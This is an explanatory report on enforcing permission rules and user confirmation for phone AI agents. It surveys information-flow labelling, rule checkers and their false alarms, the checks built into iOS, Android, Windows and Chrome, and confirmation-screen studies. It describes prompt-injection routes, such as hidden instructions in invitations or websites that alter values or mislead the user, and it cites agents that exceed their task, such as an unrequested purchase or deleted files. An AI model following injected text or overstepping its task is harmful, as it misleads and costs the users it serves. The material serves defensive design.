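Ana's rule about restaurants that "untrusted content supplied" assumes that the software can tell where a value came from. A language model blends everything it reads, so its output doesn't identify the source of each value. Systems that track data have to record the source outside the model, using labels.

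*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes two common pairs of labels: trusted or untrusted, and public or secret. When the agent combines data, the result takes the more restrictive label. A summary of ten emails is untrusted if any of them is. A finer scheme lists the people who may read each item, and combined data may go only to people on every list. If Ana and her sister may read the calendar entry, and Ana and a friend may read a message, only Ana may read a text that draws on both.

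CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, builds an agent around such labels. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years in which he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on the problem. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes how it works:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short, restricted program.
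2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. A separate model, which has no tools, extracts values such as a date or an address from untrusted text.
4. The interpreter stores each value together with its sources and permitted readers.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the arguments and their labels and answers "allow" or "deny".

For Ana, the program would contain the five steps of the errand. Text in a calendar invitation couldn't add a sixth, because the program is written before the agent opens the calendar. The text could still corrupt a value, for example by supplying a false phone number for a friend. The label would show that the number came from the invitation, and the policy could block messages to it.

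According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. But Shi and colleagues write that it makes the agent less useful and requires changes to the agent's internal structure.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents a more flexible design called FIDES. It lets the main model plan step by step but replaces untrusted results with placeholders, which the model can pass to other tools. If the task requires information from the hidden text, a separate model without tools answers in a fixed format, such as a date, which leaves little room for an injected instruction. Before any consequential call, the system checks the labels against its policy.

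With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. Costa and colleagues found the policies essential, since attacks succeeded against every design they tested without them. When the policies were enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1. With the policy checks off, it completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent because it hid the data.

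Somebody still has to assign the first labels. Ana's calendar mixes entries she typed with invitations from strangers, so a single label for the whole calendar would be too loose or too strict. She will rarely name a restaurant herself, so the agent will find most of them on the web and, under the origin rule, will nearly always have to ask her. Origin tracking also doesn't prevent accidents like the deleted lecture notes, so she still needs the limits on amounts and files.

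### Rules about earlier steps and about authority

Some violations are visible only across several calls. For example, when an agent is moving a restaurant booking from Friday to Saturday, cancelling Friday's table is harmful if the agent hasn't yet booked Saturday's. In VIGIL, Li and colleagues' system, the rule prec(ψ, ψ′) lets an action of type ψ run only if one of type ψ′ has already happened. A rule can also require that both actions concern the same object, so that checking one file doesn't count as permission to send another.

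VIGIL first converts each call into a standard record of the action, its named arguments, whether it succeeded and what it returned. A language model translates the written instructions of a skill into rules, using only terms that appear in those records. A solver then tests the records against the rules and blocks a call that breaks one. Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with three alternatives on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule and 80 didn't:

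| System | Violations caught, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 reading the whole run | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

Progent raised 47 false alarms, although it did well on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues attribute the false alarms to Progent's lists of permitted calls, which rarely covered every safe command and file. The comparison also favours VIGIL, because the researchers built this collection around violations that take several steps to appear. VIGIL's lead was small on AgentDojo, where one call usually reveals the violation.

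Even eight false alarms in 80 runs is a lot for a phone. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 tasks would break a rule. At the rates in the table, VIGIL would catch nine or ten of them and interrupt about 99 harmless tasks. In one actual false alarm, which would have annoyed Ana in particular, VIGIL flagged an agent that was rescheduling a single calendar event. The skill restricted bulk changes, but the language model had left out the word "bulk". VIGIL also missed violations inside scripts because the scripts' inner steps never appeared as tool calls. One of these scripts deleted a file without the required check.

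AIRGuard, the system from Qin and colleagues, lets an agent use outside content as information but not as authorisation to act. Ana's agent can learn from an invitation which restaurant a friend likes, but only Ana's request can authorise a payment. For each call, AIRGuard identifies the kind of action, its target, its expected effect and the content that prompted it. It then checks whether the user's task or a trusted policy covers all of this. For sensitive actions it also estimates the risk, and a high estimate can make the decision stricter but never more lenient. It chooses one of seven responses: allow, allow and log, ask, inspect, run in a sandbox, quarantine or block. It also keeps a list of earlier calls so that it can react to suspicious sequences, such as reading a password and then contacting a website.

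Qin and colleagues tested it on 100 malicious and 50 harmless tasks across files, code, finance, law and telecoms:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with AIRGuard | Harmless tasks completed, without → with AIRGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% → 6% | 94% → 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% → 1% | 90% → 72% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22% → 4% | 86% → 75% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 27% → 3% | 90% → 78% |

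With Sonnet 4.6, stopping six more attacks out of 100 meant losing nine of the 50 harmless tasks. That loss may be acceptable for bank transfers, but it is too high for setting timers. Two competing defences, ARGUS and MELON, lost even more harmless tasks on this test. The loss was smaller on a second benchmark, about malicious skills, where AIRGuard cut the success rate of attacks on Sonnet 4.6 from 36.3% to 5.5% and lowered the completion rate for harmless tasks from 88% to 84%.

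### Tasks that nobody foresaw

Critics of fixed rules can point out that people use agents precisely for tasks no developer planned. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete everything due today in a to-do app. The right actions depend on the tasks on the list, so nobody can write exact rules for them in advance.

Fixing the plan early can fail badly. In *VIGIL* (a different system with the same name), Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied malicious tools that return false error messages and fake instructions. Under these attacks, defences with rigid plans typically completed fewer than 12% of tasks because they couldn't adapt when a step failed. Lin and colleagues' system explores several possible paths and checks each against the user's request before it acts. It more than doubled the completion rate, but 8 to 12% of the attacks still succeeded.

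Rules can also be added during the task. Progent proposes new permissions as the agent learns more. *Sapien* (2026) describes permitted tasks as patterns of tool calls with gaps, which the system fills with more detailed rules once it has the information it needs. For Ana's errand, the pattern could require a search, a booking and a cancellation in that order, and leave the choice of restaurant open until the search is done. Sapien can also have a language model judge some conditions written in plain language, which covers more cases but is less certain than a fixed check.

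Many useful rules don't depend on the task. A spending limit of 100 euros, a ban on messages to unknown numbers and a requirement to unlock the phone apply whether the agent is booking a dinner, planning a holiday or editing a to-do list. A developer can write these rules by hand, let a model draft narrower ones for each task, and have the agent ask the user about any action that neither set covers. This limits the damage an unforeseen action can do, but it can't ensure that the agent makes good choices within those limits.

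Developers can't yet write such rules once and use them everywhere. Progent expresses its rules in JSON Schema, a widely used format for describing data, while AgentSpec, VIGIL and Sapien each have their own language. Cloud companies have mature permission languages, but Li and colleagues note that these apply to single requests and don't cover the order of calls or the flow of values between them. The Model Context Protocol's annotations also have no field for preconditions.

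## What iOS, Android and Windows check before an agent acts

To enforce rules like Ana's, a developer first needs to know which checks the device already makes. iOS can ask the user about a particular action. Android mostly checks whether an agent may use a particular app, and Windows checks which folders it may open. All these checks leave gaps that the app or the agent has to fill.

### How Siri decides whether to ask

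Suppose Ana asks Siri to move a calendar entry from Friday to Saturday. Her calendar app has declared this action as an intent, the App Intents term for an action an app offers to the system. The intent adopts Apple's schema for updating an event and inherits the schema's metadata about side effects.

Apple describes what happens after the model has chosen an intent:

1. The system passes the intent's risk metadata to a risk evaluator.
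2. The risk evaluator combines this metadata with the current state of the system to work out an overall risk.
3. If the risk is high, the system asks the user to confirm.
4. If the user declines, the system never calls the app. If the user agrees, or the risk is low, the app's code runs.

Apple's presenters give three examples of side effects that can make an action risky: deleting something from the device, sending data out, and updating shared content. Ana shares her calendar with her sister, so changing it may count as updating shared content. She may be more likely to see a confirmation than someone with a private calendar, but Apple doesn't guarantee one.

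The presenters don't explain how high a risk has to be before the system requests confirmation, or which facts about the system affect that decision. The same action can need confirmation in one situation and not in another, as with the kitchen timer. This spares users some pointless questions, but developers can't be sure when the question will appear. A developer who needs approval every time has to build that request into the app.

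### What a developer can set on an intent

Siri works from the lock screen, so someone who picks up a locked phone could use it to reach an app. Each intent has an authentication policy, which can require the user to unlock the device first. A schema comes with a default policy based on how sensitive the action and its data are. The developer can make this policy stricter, but if they try to weaken it, the app fails to build and the error message shows the minimum policy allowed.

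For a custom intent, which adopts no schema, the developer sets the policy directly. One line is enough to require an unlocked device:

```swift
static var authenticationPolicy: IntentAuthenticationPolicy = .requiresAuthentication
```

This line does the same job as the first of Ana's rules, which denies every change while the phone is locked.

Apple assigns risk metadata to every intent, but its presenters show no setting for developers to mark a custom intent as destructive or raise the risk assigned to an intent that has a schema.

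A developer can still ask for confirmation in code by calling the App Intents method `requestConfirmation` while an intent is running. The code then pauses until the user answers, and a refusal raises an error. In a restaurant app, a cancellation intent could look up the current fee, ask Ana whether she accepts 40 euros, and contact the restaurant only if she agrees. But the system doesn't check that the developer has put the question before the cancellation.

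This may not help with Ana's two restaurants, since Siri may be unable to call an intent outside Apple's schemas.

### The hook in a developer's own agent

Developers have more control if they build their own agent with Apple's Foundation Models framework. The framework's hook for blocking tool calls is called `onToolCall`. When the developer's code raises an error there, the agent's loop carries on without running the tool. Apple's example asks the user to confirm every order of tea. The same hook could enforce the rule that Ana's agent must book Saturday's table before it gives up Friday's:

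```swift
.onToolCall { call in
    if call.toolName == "cancelBooking" && !saturdayIsBooked {
        throw ErrandError.bookSaturdayFirst
    }
}
```

The developer's own code, not the model, sets `saturdayIsBooked` to true once the restaurant has accepted the booking.

The hook runs before every tool call, so one piece of code can cover all the tools. But both Apple's example and the one above let through any tool they don't list. A safer version lists the harmless tools and asks for confirmation before running any others.

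A second hook, `historyTransform`, changes what the model reads. It can put markers around text from strangers to tell the model not to trust it, or replace personal data with a placeholder. The markers don't guarantee that the model will distrust the text, and an attacker may find wording that counteracts them. Replacing the data is more reliable because the model can't leak data it never received. The changes last for only one pass through the loop, so the code must repeat them on each pass.

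Neither hook applies when Siri calls an app, because the hooks belong to the developer's own agent. Two posts on Apple's developer forum ask for something similar in Siri. The first, *Enhancement*, requests a hook that would receive the intent, its parameters and the identity of the calling agent, and return "allow", "warn", "deny" or "require confirmation". The person who posted it already distributes a tool of this kind for coding agents. The second, *Pre-Effectuation Execution Finality for Siri and App Intents*, suggests separating permission to call an action from permission for that particular action to take effect. The system could then hold a payment while it checked the amount and recipient. Neither thread shows a reply from Apple, so the posts aren't evidence that it plans such a feature.

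### One call through Android's AppFunctions

On Android, a restaurant app can declare a `cancelBooking` function even if no template for it exists, because AppFunctions doesn't require one. Suppose Gemini calls this function for Ana's Friday table. A developer who writes as utzcoz (2026) read Android's source code in March and traced the checks that follow:

| Order | What Android checks | Error if the check fails |
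|---|---|---|
| 1 | The calling app is the one it claims to be, and it may act for this user of the phone. | Android rejects the call |
| 2 | The rules set by an employer or other administrator allow the call. | Enterprise policy disallows it |
| 3 | The agent has the general permission and has access to this app. | Denied |
| 4 | The function is switched on. | Disabled |
| 5 | The restaurant app contains the service that runs the function. | System error |

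If all five checks succeed, Android connects to the restaurant app, runs the function and adds the call to an access history.

For the third check, the agent first needs the `EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS` permission, which, according to Google, Android grants only to authorised system assistants. An app can call its own functions without this permission. The agent must also be on a list of approved agents, which pairs each app's name with its signing certificate so that a fake app can't pass by copying Gemini's name. Finally, the agent needs access to each app it uses. Android stores this access separately for each pair of agent and app, and a user's choice overrides an administrator's.

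The restaurant app controls the fourth check. Google's *AppFunctionManager* describes a method that lets an app switch its functions on and off. The app could use it to disable `cancelBooking` while Ana has no bookings. But the switch affects the whole function, whatever the arguments. If the app turned cancellation off at 18:00 on Thursday to protect Ana from the fee, she also couldn't cancel a booking for next month, even if cancelling it were still free.

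None of the five checks covers the amount of the fee or whether the phone is unlocked. The restaurant app can check the fee in its own code when the call arrives. Google's sample app for notes and tasks similarly returns an error if a new task has neither a title nor content. If there is a fee, `cancelBooking` could return the amount instead of cancelling, so that the agent can ask Ana.

However, the restaurant app can't apply stricter rules to an agent it distrusts. According to Google's *android.app.appfunctions*, from Android 17 onwards apps receive an empty string instead of the calling agent's name. Google also strongly recommends that a function behave the same way for every caller. Android and the user therefore decide which agents to trust.

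### Android has no label for "ask first"

A developer might hope to mark `cancelBooking` as an action that always needs the user's approval. Google's *AppFunctionMetadata* lists what a function's description can contain, and Android defines no such label. A description can declare:

- the function's identifier
- whether the function is on by default
- whether it belongs to the whole app or to one open screen
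- the template it follows, if any
- who may call it: only the app itself, system callers with a special permission, or any approved agent.

If the developer leaves out the last item, any approved agent may call the function. There is no standard field for listing side effects or costs, or for requiring an unlocked device or a confirmation.

Developers can add their own fields, such as `requiresConfirmation`, and Android passes these to the agent. But Google doesn't guarantee that such fields will be available or consistent across devices, and Android doesn't act on them, so the field would only be a hint, like the annotations in the Model Context Protocol. Google also lets developers describe patterns and constraints for a whole app to guide agents. A developer could write "Book the new table before cancelling the old one" there, but an agent could ignore it, just as it could ignore a rule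 in a prompt.

A tool's label can lead to a confirmation request if the agent's own software supports it, but the result may vary by platform. The bug report *Android ChatGPT blocks Apps SDK widget app destructive tool before MCP* describes a Model Context Protocol tool that deletes a zone from a map and that its developer had marked as destructive. According to the report, ChatGPT asked for confirmation on the web and on iOS and then ran the tool. On two Android phones, ChatGPT blocked the call before it reached the developer's server.

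### Consent for a session

Version 37.2 of Android's programming interface lets the user consent to a whole task. An agent creates a session and names the apps it plans to use. According to Google's *AppInteractionManager*, Android gives the agent a consent screen to open if the user's consent is needed. The agent can then attach the session to each function call.

The session is meant to avoid repeated permission requests. In an example from Google's *AppInteractionSession*, an agent that needs the same app twice during one conversation doesn't have to ask again. The session ends when the agent closes it or when it reaches a maximum lifetime, which Google's description doesn't specify.

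For Ana's errand, the agent might create a session for her calendar, her messaging app and the two restaurants' apps. Her consent would let it move the calendar entry and message her three friends. It could also send a different message to someone else, if the messaging app offers that function, because Ana would have approved the agent's use of the app but not any particular message. An instruction hidden in a calendar invitation could cause the agent to send such a message.

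**A session is also not a transaction.** Its methods update the session, close it, and add or remove a listener that reports when it closes. None of them can commit the steps together or roll them back. If the session reaches its time limit after the agent has booked Saturday's table but before it has cancelled Friday's, Android notifies the agent that the session has closed, but Ana still has both bookings.

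When an app registers several functions in one request, Android registers all of them or none, but it offers no such guarantee for running several functions.

### Older apps default to "always allow"

An app has to opt in before its users get the new consent by default. The developer does this by setting `PROPERTY_SUPPORT_APP_FUNCTION_USER_CONTROL` in the app's manifest, the file that describes the app to Android.

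If the developer sets this property to true, Android does not give agents "always allow" access when the user installs the app. If the developer sets it to false or leaves it out, agents get that access by default. Google does this so that existing apps keep working, but Ana may never see a consent screen for an older restaurant app as a result. In the Model Context Protocol, by contrast, a missing annotation makes a tool look more dangerous.

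Ana can restrict the access in Android's settings. Version 37.2 adds screens that show all agents, the apps one agent can use, the agents that can use one app, and one agent's access to one app. These screens help only if she knows the access exists. Google plans to ignore the property in a future release but has not given a date. The documentation also still includes the earlier method for calling a function without a session.

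### Has version 37.2 shipped?

Version 37.2 very probably reached Pixel phones in November. Bonggolto (2026), in *Android 17 QPR2 is here*, reported on 10 November that Google had released the second quarterly update to Android 17. According to Google's (2026) notes on the last beta, this update includes a minor release of the programming interface. Google's *API Diff Specification* (2026) lists the session classes as new in 37.2. Google generated that list on 28 August, the same day it released the update's fourth beta.

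Access to the new consent is still limited. An outside developer has to join a developer preview to connect an app's functions to Gemini. Before the connected app is published, only people on the developer's list of testers can use it.

In the same update, Android requires confirmation for one dangerous action. Scammers sometimes persuade people to dial a code that forwards their calls. Android now shows a system dialog before such a code runs and blocks ordinary apps from sending it in the background. Google chose which action to protect, and AppFunctions gives developers no way to request the same protection for `cancelBooking`.

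### Consent for screen automation

If a restaurant's app has no declared functions, an agent may be able to operate the app's screen through a framework called Computer Control. According to Google's *Android Computer Control*, only assistants that the phone's manufacturer has preloaded and that hold a special permission can use the framework. The assistant requests a session for up to six apps, which it uses one after another.

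The first time the assistant tries to use an app, Android shows a permission dialog. In the source code that utzcoz examined, the user can choose "Allow", "Don't Allow" or "Always Allow", and the last choice lets the assistant start later sessions without asking. The dialog guards against malicious apps that try to trick the user into tapping a button underneath another window.

Android also refuses to start a session while the phone is locked. But utzcoz found this check only at the start, and locking the phone isn't listed among the events that end a session. An assistant can request that the display it works on stay unlocked, which is useful for a task that runs in the background while the phone is in Ana's pocket. Ana therefore can't count on the lock button to stop the agent.

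During the session, the app runs on a virtual display separate from Ana's physical screen, and she can watch it through a live view. Android blocks the system's permission screens on the virtual display, so the agent can't grant itself new permissions by tapping "Allow". A strict mode also limits the agent to the apps named for the session. The framework was still changing in the spring. The March code allowed five sessions at once, while Google's May guide allows one.

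The checks are weakest for purchases. InfoQ (2026) reported that confirmation would be mandatory for sensitive actions such as purchases, but Google wrote only that Gemini is "designed to alert users" before it completes one. According to Google's guide, the assistant can hand control to the user to confirm a transaction, but neither the guide nor utzcoz's analysis describes a system check that forces it to do so. The alert therefore seems to depend on Gemini identifying that the next tap will pay Ana's 60-euro deposit, and another manufacturer's assistant might not request confirmation at all.

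The restaurant's developer has little influence over this. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* says that developers are "fully in control" with AppFunctions, but that the preloaded assistant is in control with Computer Control. The guide describes no way for developers to attach conditions to a button. The developer can still protect the payment inside the app, for example by requiring a fingerprint before it charges the deposit. An agent that can only tap and type would then need Ana to provide the fingerprint.

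### Windows and Chrome

Microsoft began testing a feature called agent workspace with Windows 11 users in late 2025. An agent in a workspace has its own desktop and user account, so Windows can give it fewer rights than the person it works for. The feature was off by default, and only an administrator of the computer could turn it on.

In the first test version, turning the feature on also gave agents access to six personal folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Pictures, Music and Videos. Microsoft changed this in December 2025, and agents then needed the user's permission to open them. The user could choose to always allow access, decide each time, or never allow it.

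This consent can keep an agent out of Ana's photos, but once an agent has access to Documents, the folder permission doesn't distinguish between reading a file and deleting it. If the law professor's lecture notes had been in that folder, the permission alone wouldn't have protected them from deletion.

Chrome's agent works on websites, so Google built its checks around sites and web actions. In December 2025, Google's security team described three points at which the agent involves the user:

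- **Sensitive sites.** Chrome checks the address against a list and asks before the agent opens, for example, a banking or medical site.
- **Signing in.** Chrome asks before the agent uses a saved password, and the model never sees the password itself.
- **Consequential actions.** Before a purchase, a payment or a message, the agent tries to get permission or asks the user to complete the step.

The first check is predictable because it uses a fixed list. The third depends on the agent recognising what a button does, as on Android. Google added a second model that compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can reject it. This model receives a description of the action but not the web page, so hidden text on the page can't reach it directly. Chrome also limits which sites the agent can read from and act on during a task.

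If Ana booked through a restaurant's website, Chrome would probably ask her before paying the deposit. It might not ask before cancelling Friday's table, because the cancellation is free and may not look consequential. These descriptions of Windows and Chrome are a year old, so a developer should check the current behaviour before relying on it.

### What the platforms cover

The table compares these checks with the conditions Ana's errand needs. "Declare" means the developer sets a value and the platform enforces it without further code in the app.

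| Condition | What a platform enforces | What an app can declare |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is an approved one | Android checks the agent's permission, and for AppFunctions also its certificate. | Android: who may call each function |
| The user lets this agent use this app | Android checks access for each pair of agent and app, and asks before screen automation. | Android: support for user control, which removes the "always allow" default |
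| The device is unlocked | iOS applies the intent's policy. Android checks when a screen automation session starts. | iOS: a policy, which can't be weaker than the schema's |
| The user approves this particular action | iOS asks if it rates the risk as high. Chrome asks at the points above. | Nothing on iOS or Android, although an iOS intent can ask in its own code |
| The agent may open these files | Windows asks about six personal folders. | Nothing, because the user decides |
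| The cost is within a limit | No general check on iOS or Android | Nothing |
| The recipient is already known | No general check on iOS or Android | Nothing |
| The arguments come from a trusted source | No general check on iOS or Android, although Apple's risk evaluator considers the context | Nothing |
| Nobody has changed the data since the agent read it | No general check on iOS or Android | Nothing |
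| An earlier step has succeeded | No general check on iOS or Android | Nothing |

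## Asking the user to confirm

Several of Ana's rules return "ask", and a phone's own checks can trigger a request for confirmation, for example when iOS rates an action as high-risk. The user may be cooking, driving or asleep when the request arrives. A developer has to decide when to ask, what to show, how long an approval lasts, and what happens if nobody answers. These choices matter because people often approve requests without reading them.

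### Do people read the requests?

In its manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asks before it runs commands or changes files. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave a figure of 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, although some of them may just have wanted a different plan.

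An experiment in the August article provides more direct evidence. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own files, so they had less to lose than Ana does. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change.

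People did better in a shorter study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. Even so, 11 of the 34 people in this group let the assistant buy a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested, though some of them may have liked the idea.

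Other users turn off the requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

Security researchers saw the same habits long before AI agents. In 2010, Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell found that people accept a consent dialog with little thought when it looks familiar. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues reported in 2012 that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. But in 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Felt found that the effect of browser warnings depended strongly on their design, so a better-designed request can make a difference.

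### What the request should show

Suppose the agent has found a table for Saturday at a restaurant called Trattoria Verde, which takes the 60-euro deposit. Here are a poor and a good way to ask Ana about it:

| | Poor | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "I've found a lovely place for Saturday! Shall I finish up?" | Pay 60 euros to "Trattoria Verde" and book a table for 4 on Saturday at 20:00 |
| Ana's request | Not shown | "Move the dinner to Saturday" |
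| Undoing it | Not shown | Full refund until Friday 12:00, no refund after that |
| Source | Not shown | The agent found this restaurant on the web. |
| Buttons | "Yes", "Always allow" | "Pay 60 euros", "Find another restaurant", "Stop the errand" |

The model wrote the poor version, which is risky because anyone who misleads the model can also change what Ana reads. For example, a hidden instruction on a restaurant's website could make the model describe the deposit as a free reservation. The system should instead fill in a fixed template from the saved copy of the call. Similarly, Anthropic removes Claude's messages before software reviews Claude's actions, so that the messages can't lead the reviewer to a bad decision.

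A template doesn't remove every risk, because outsiders write some of the text that fills it. A restaurant could register under the name "Trattoria Verde (no deposit)". The template should put such text in quotation marks, limit its length, and take the amount from the payment itself.

Even a request that shows an action's exact arguments may also not show the user what the action does. A request to run `python3 setup.py` shows the whole command, but whoever approves it also approves everything inside the script. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent fills a file called `report.csv` with raw invoice rows and later asks to send it to the auditor. The request shows the correct recipient and an ordinary file name, but not the invoice rows.

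Their solution records which data each file came from and states the consequence in one sentence, next to the user's original restriction. They tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer saw only one kind and judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
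| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The difference between the full log and the organised version could be due to chance, since only 20 people saw each. The organised version also did no better when the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps. Real users see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did, so they are likely to be less alert.

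A request can also contain too much information. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use the agents Operator and Manus for tasks such as planning a holiday, and found that the agents produced an overwhelming amount of communication. The good version for Ana therefore leaves out the restaurants the agent rejected and the pages it read.

Its three buttons follow advice in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. The paper recommends that requests make clear whether an action can be undone, and that users be able to reject one action without rejecting the whole approach. If Ana could only answer "no", her answer wouldn't show whether she disliked the restaurant or had changed her mind about Saturday.

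### When fewer requests catch more

Many agents ask for confirmation only at the end of a task, which is too late if a message has already gone out. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested mid-task checks with 48 people. Participants finished 13.54% faster with these checks than with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred them. The method places checks where they save the most time, including time spent redoing faulty work. But redoing the work cannot take back a sent message, so an irreversible step needs its own confirmation request just before it runs.

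Asking at every step would cover all of these cases, but it also wears the user out. A small calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a task has 40 steps, one of which is harmful. Let *q* be the chance that the software asks about the harmful step, and *r* the chance that the user refuses it when asked. Then

chance of catching it = *q* × *r*.

Assume that the harmful step is equally likely to be any of the 40, and that *r* falls in a straight line from 17% at the first request to 5% at the fifty-first, which roughly matches Anthropic's experiment. Then *r* averages 12.3% over the 40 requests and 16.8% over the first three.

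| Requests | *q* | *r* | Harmful step caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| At all 40 steps | 100% | 12.3% | 12% |
| At 3 random steps | 7.5% | 16.8% | 1% |
| At 3 steps chosen by good rules | 90% | 16.8% | 15% |
| At the same 3 steps, with a better screen | 90% | 50% | 45% |

The 90% and 50% are assumptions. The 50% lies between the 17% in Anthropic's experiment and the 76% of unsafe requests that people refused with the best screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues. If a better screen doesn't raise *r*, three requests stop the harmful step more often than 40 do only when the rules pick out that step at least 74% of the time. If *r* is 50%, the rules need to pick it out only 25% of the time. A better screen takes longer to read, but three detailed requests still take less time in total than 40 short ones. At the median times in the table of screens, the three take less than two minutes and the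 40 take almost 11.

Yan's study is evidence against simply asking users less often. In one group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions itself and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. Users in this group blocked 53.9% of those seven, slightly less than the 59.6% blocked by users who were asked about all 18 actions. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, but the result suggests that any gain has to come from choosing the right steps and explaining them better.

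Ana's errand needs only two or three confirmation requests. One covers the deposit, and another shows the text of the message and the names of all three friends. A third is needed only if cancelling Friday's table would cost money.

### How long an approval lasts

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. The researchers used a language model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts, then read a sample of 240 excerpts themselves. Users objected to repeated requests for something they had already approved, and to requests that came where they couldn't answer, rather than to being asked at all. One user complained that a Mac Mini kept requesting permission to do what the user had just told it to do. Another ran the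 agent on a machine without a screen, where the approval dialogs never appeared, and had to keep a browser window open to approve each step by hand.

Ma and colleagues propose that an approval should persist within the scope the user granted, and that the agent should request approval through the channel it already uses to reach that person. They haven't tested either idea. Their data come from early adopters and count posts rather than people, so one frustrated user may be counted many times. Still, both complaints point to faults that a developer can fix without removing any protection.

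Keeping the scope of an approval narrow is difficult. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a request. Many of these rules covered every Python script, for example, which in practice allows almost anything. Software can also widen an approval by guessing from past approvals what the user would allow. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a series of quick approvals is a poor reason to stop asking.

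The scope of Ana's approval should depend on the action. The deposit needs a single-use approval. Her approval of the messages can last for the whole errand but cover only the three friends, so the agent needn't ask again before telling them which entrance to use. The request should offer these scopes, because an "always allow" button next to a payment makes it easy to approve far more than necessary.

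### If nobody answers

If the agent asks about the deposit on Wednesday night, when Ana is asleep, it should wait for her answer, because silence shouldn't count as approval of a payment. Ana still has Friday's table while it waits, because her rules don't let the agent cancel that booking before making Saturday's.

Waiting for Ana's answer can also cost her money, because cancelling Friday's table costs 40 euros from Thursday at 18:00. The request should state that deadline, and the agent should remind Ana before it passes, on a device she is using. If she answers at 13:00 on Friday, the deposit is no longer refundable and the request on her screen is out of date. The software then has to discard her answer and show her a new request with the current terms.

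Some agents run where nobody can answer. When Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the program asks the user. If it is running without an interface, it ends the run instead. This prevents further damage but can leave the work half finished.

### Asking through the Model Context Protocol

Elicitation is the feature that lets a server ask the user for something in the middle of a tool call. Since July, the rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026) have required the server to return the question as the result of the call, and no longer let it send one on its own. If Trattoria Verde had a server, its question might look like this:

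```json
{
  "method": "elicitation/create",
  "params": {
    "mode": "form",
    "message": "This booking needs a 60-euro deposit. Do you accept?",
    "requestedSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "accept_deposit": { "type": "boolean" }
      },
      "required": ["accept_deposit"]
    }
  }
}
```

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines three replies to a server's question. "Accept" means that the user submitted the form, "decline" that they explicitly refused, and "cancel" that they closed it without choosing. Distinguishing "decline" from "cancel" is useful because a server might offer an alternative after a refusal but ask again later after a dismissal.

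Servers must not use a form to request passwords or card details. Instead, the server sends a web address, and the client shows the user the domain and asks for consent before opening it. Ana's card number never passes through the model. In this mode, "accept" means only that she agreed to open the page. She may close it without paying, so the agent has to check with the restaurant before it cancels Friday's table.

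Elicitation has three weaknesses as a safeguard. The server writes the message, so a dishonest restaurant could leave out the deposit. The client must show which server sent the request, but it should also add its own line with the amount. The server can also set default answers, and the specification recommends that clients fill them in, so a well-designed client would ignore a default of "yes" for a payment. The most serious weakness is that elicitation happens only if the server requests it. If the server charges the deposit without doing so, only a check in the phone or the agent app can stop the call.

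The request also has no field for how long an answer stays valid. *Elicitation stabilized* (2026) announced a similar feature in July for the Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to editors. That version defines whether a request belongs to a session, a tool call or another request.

### Alternatives to asking each time

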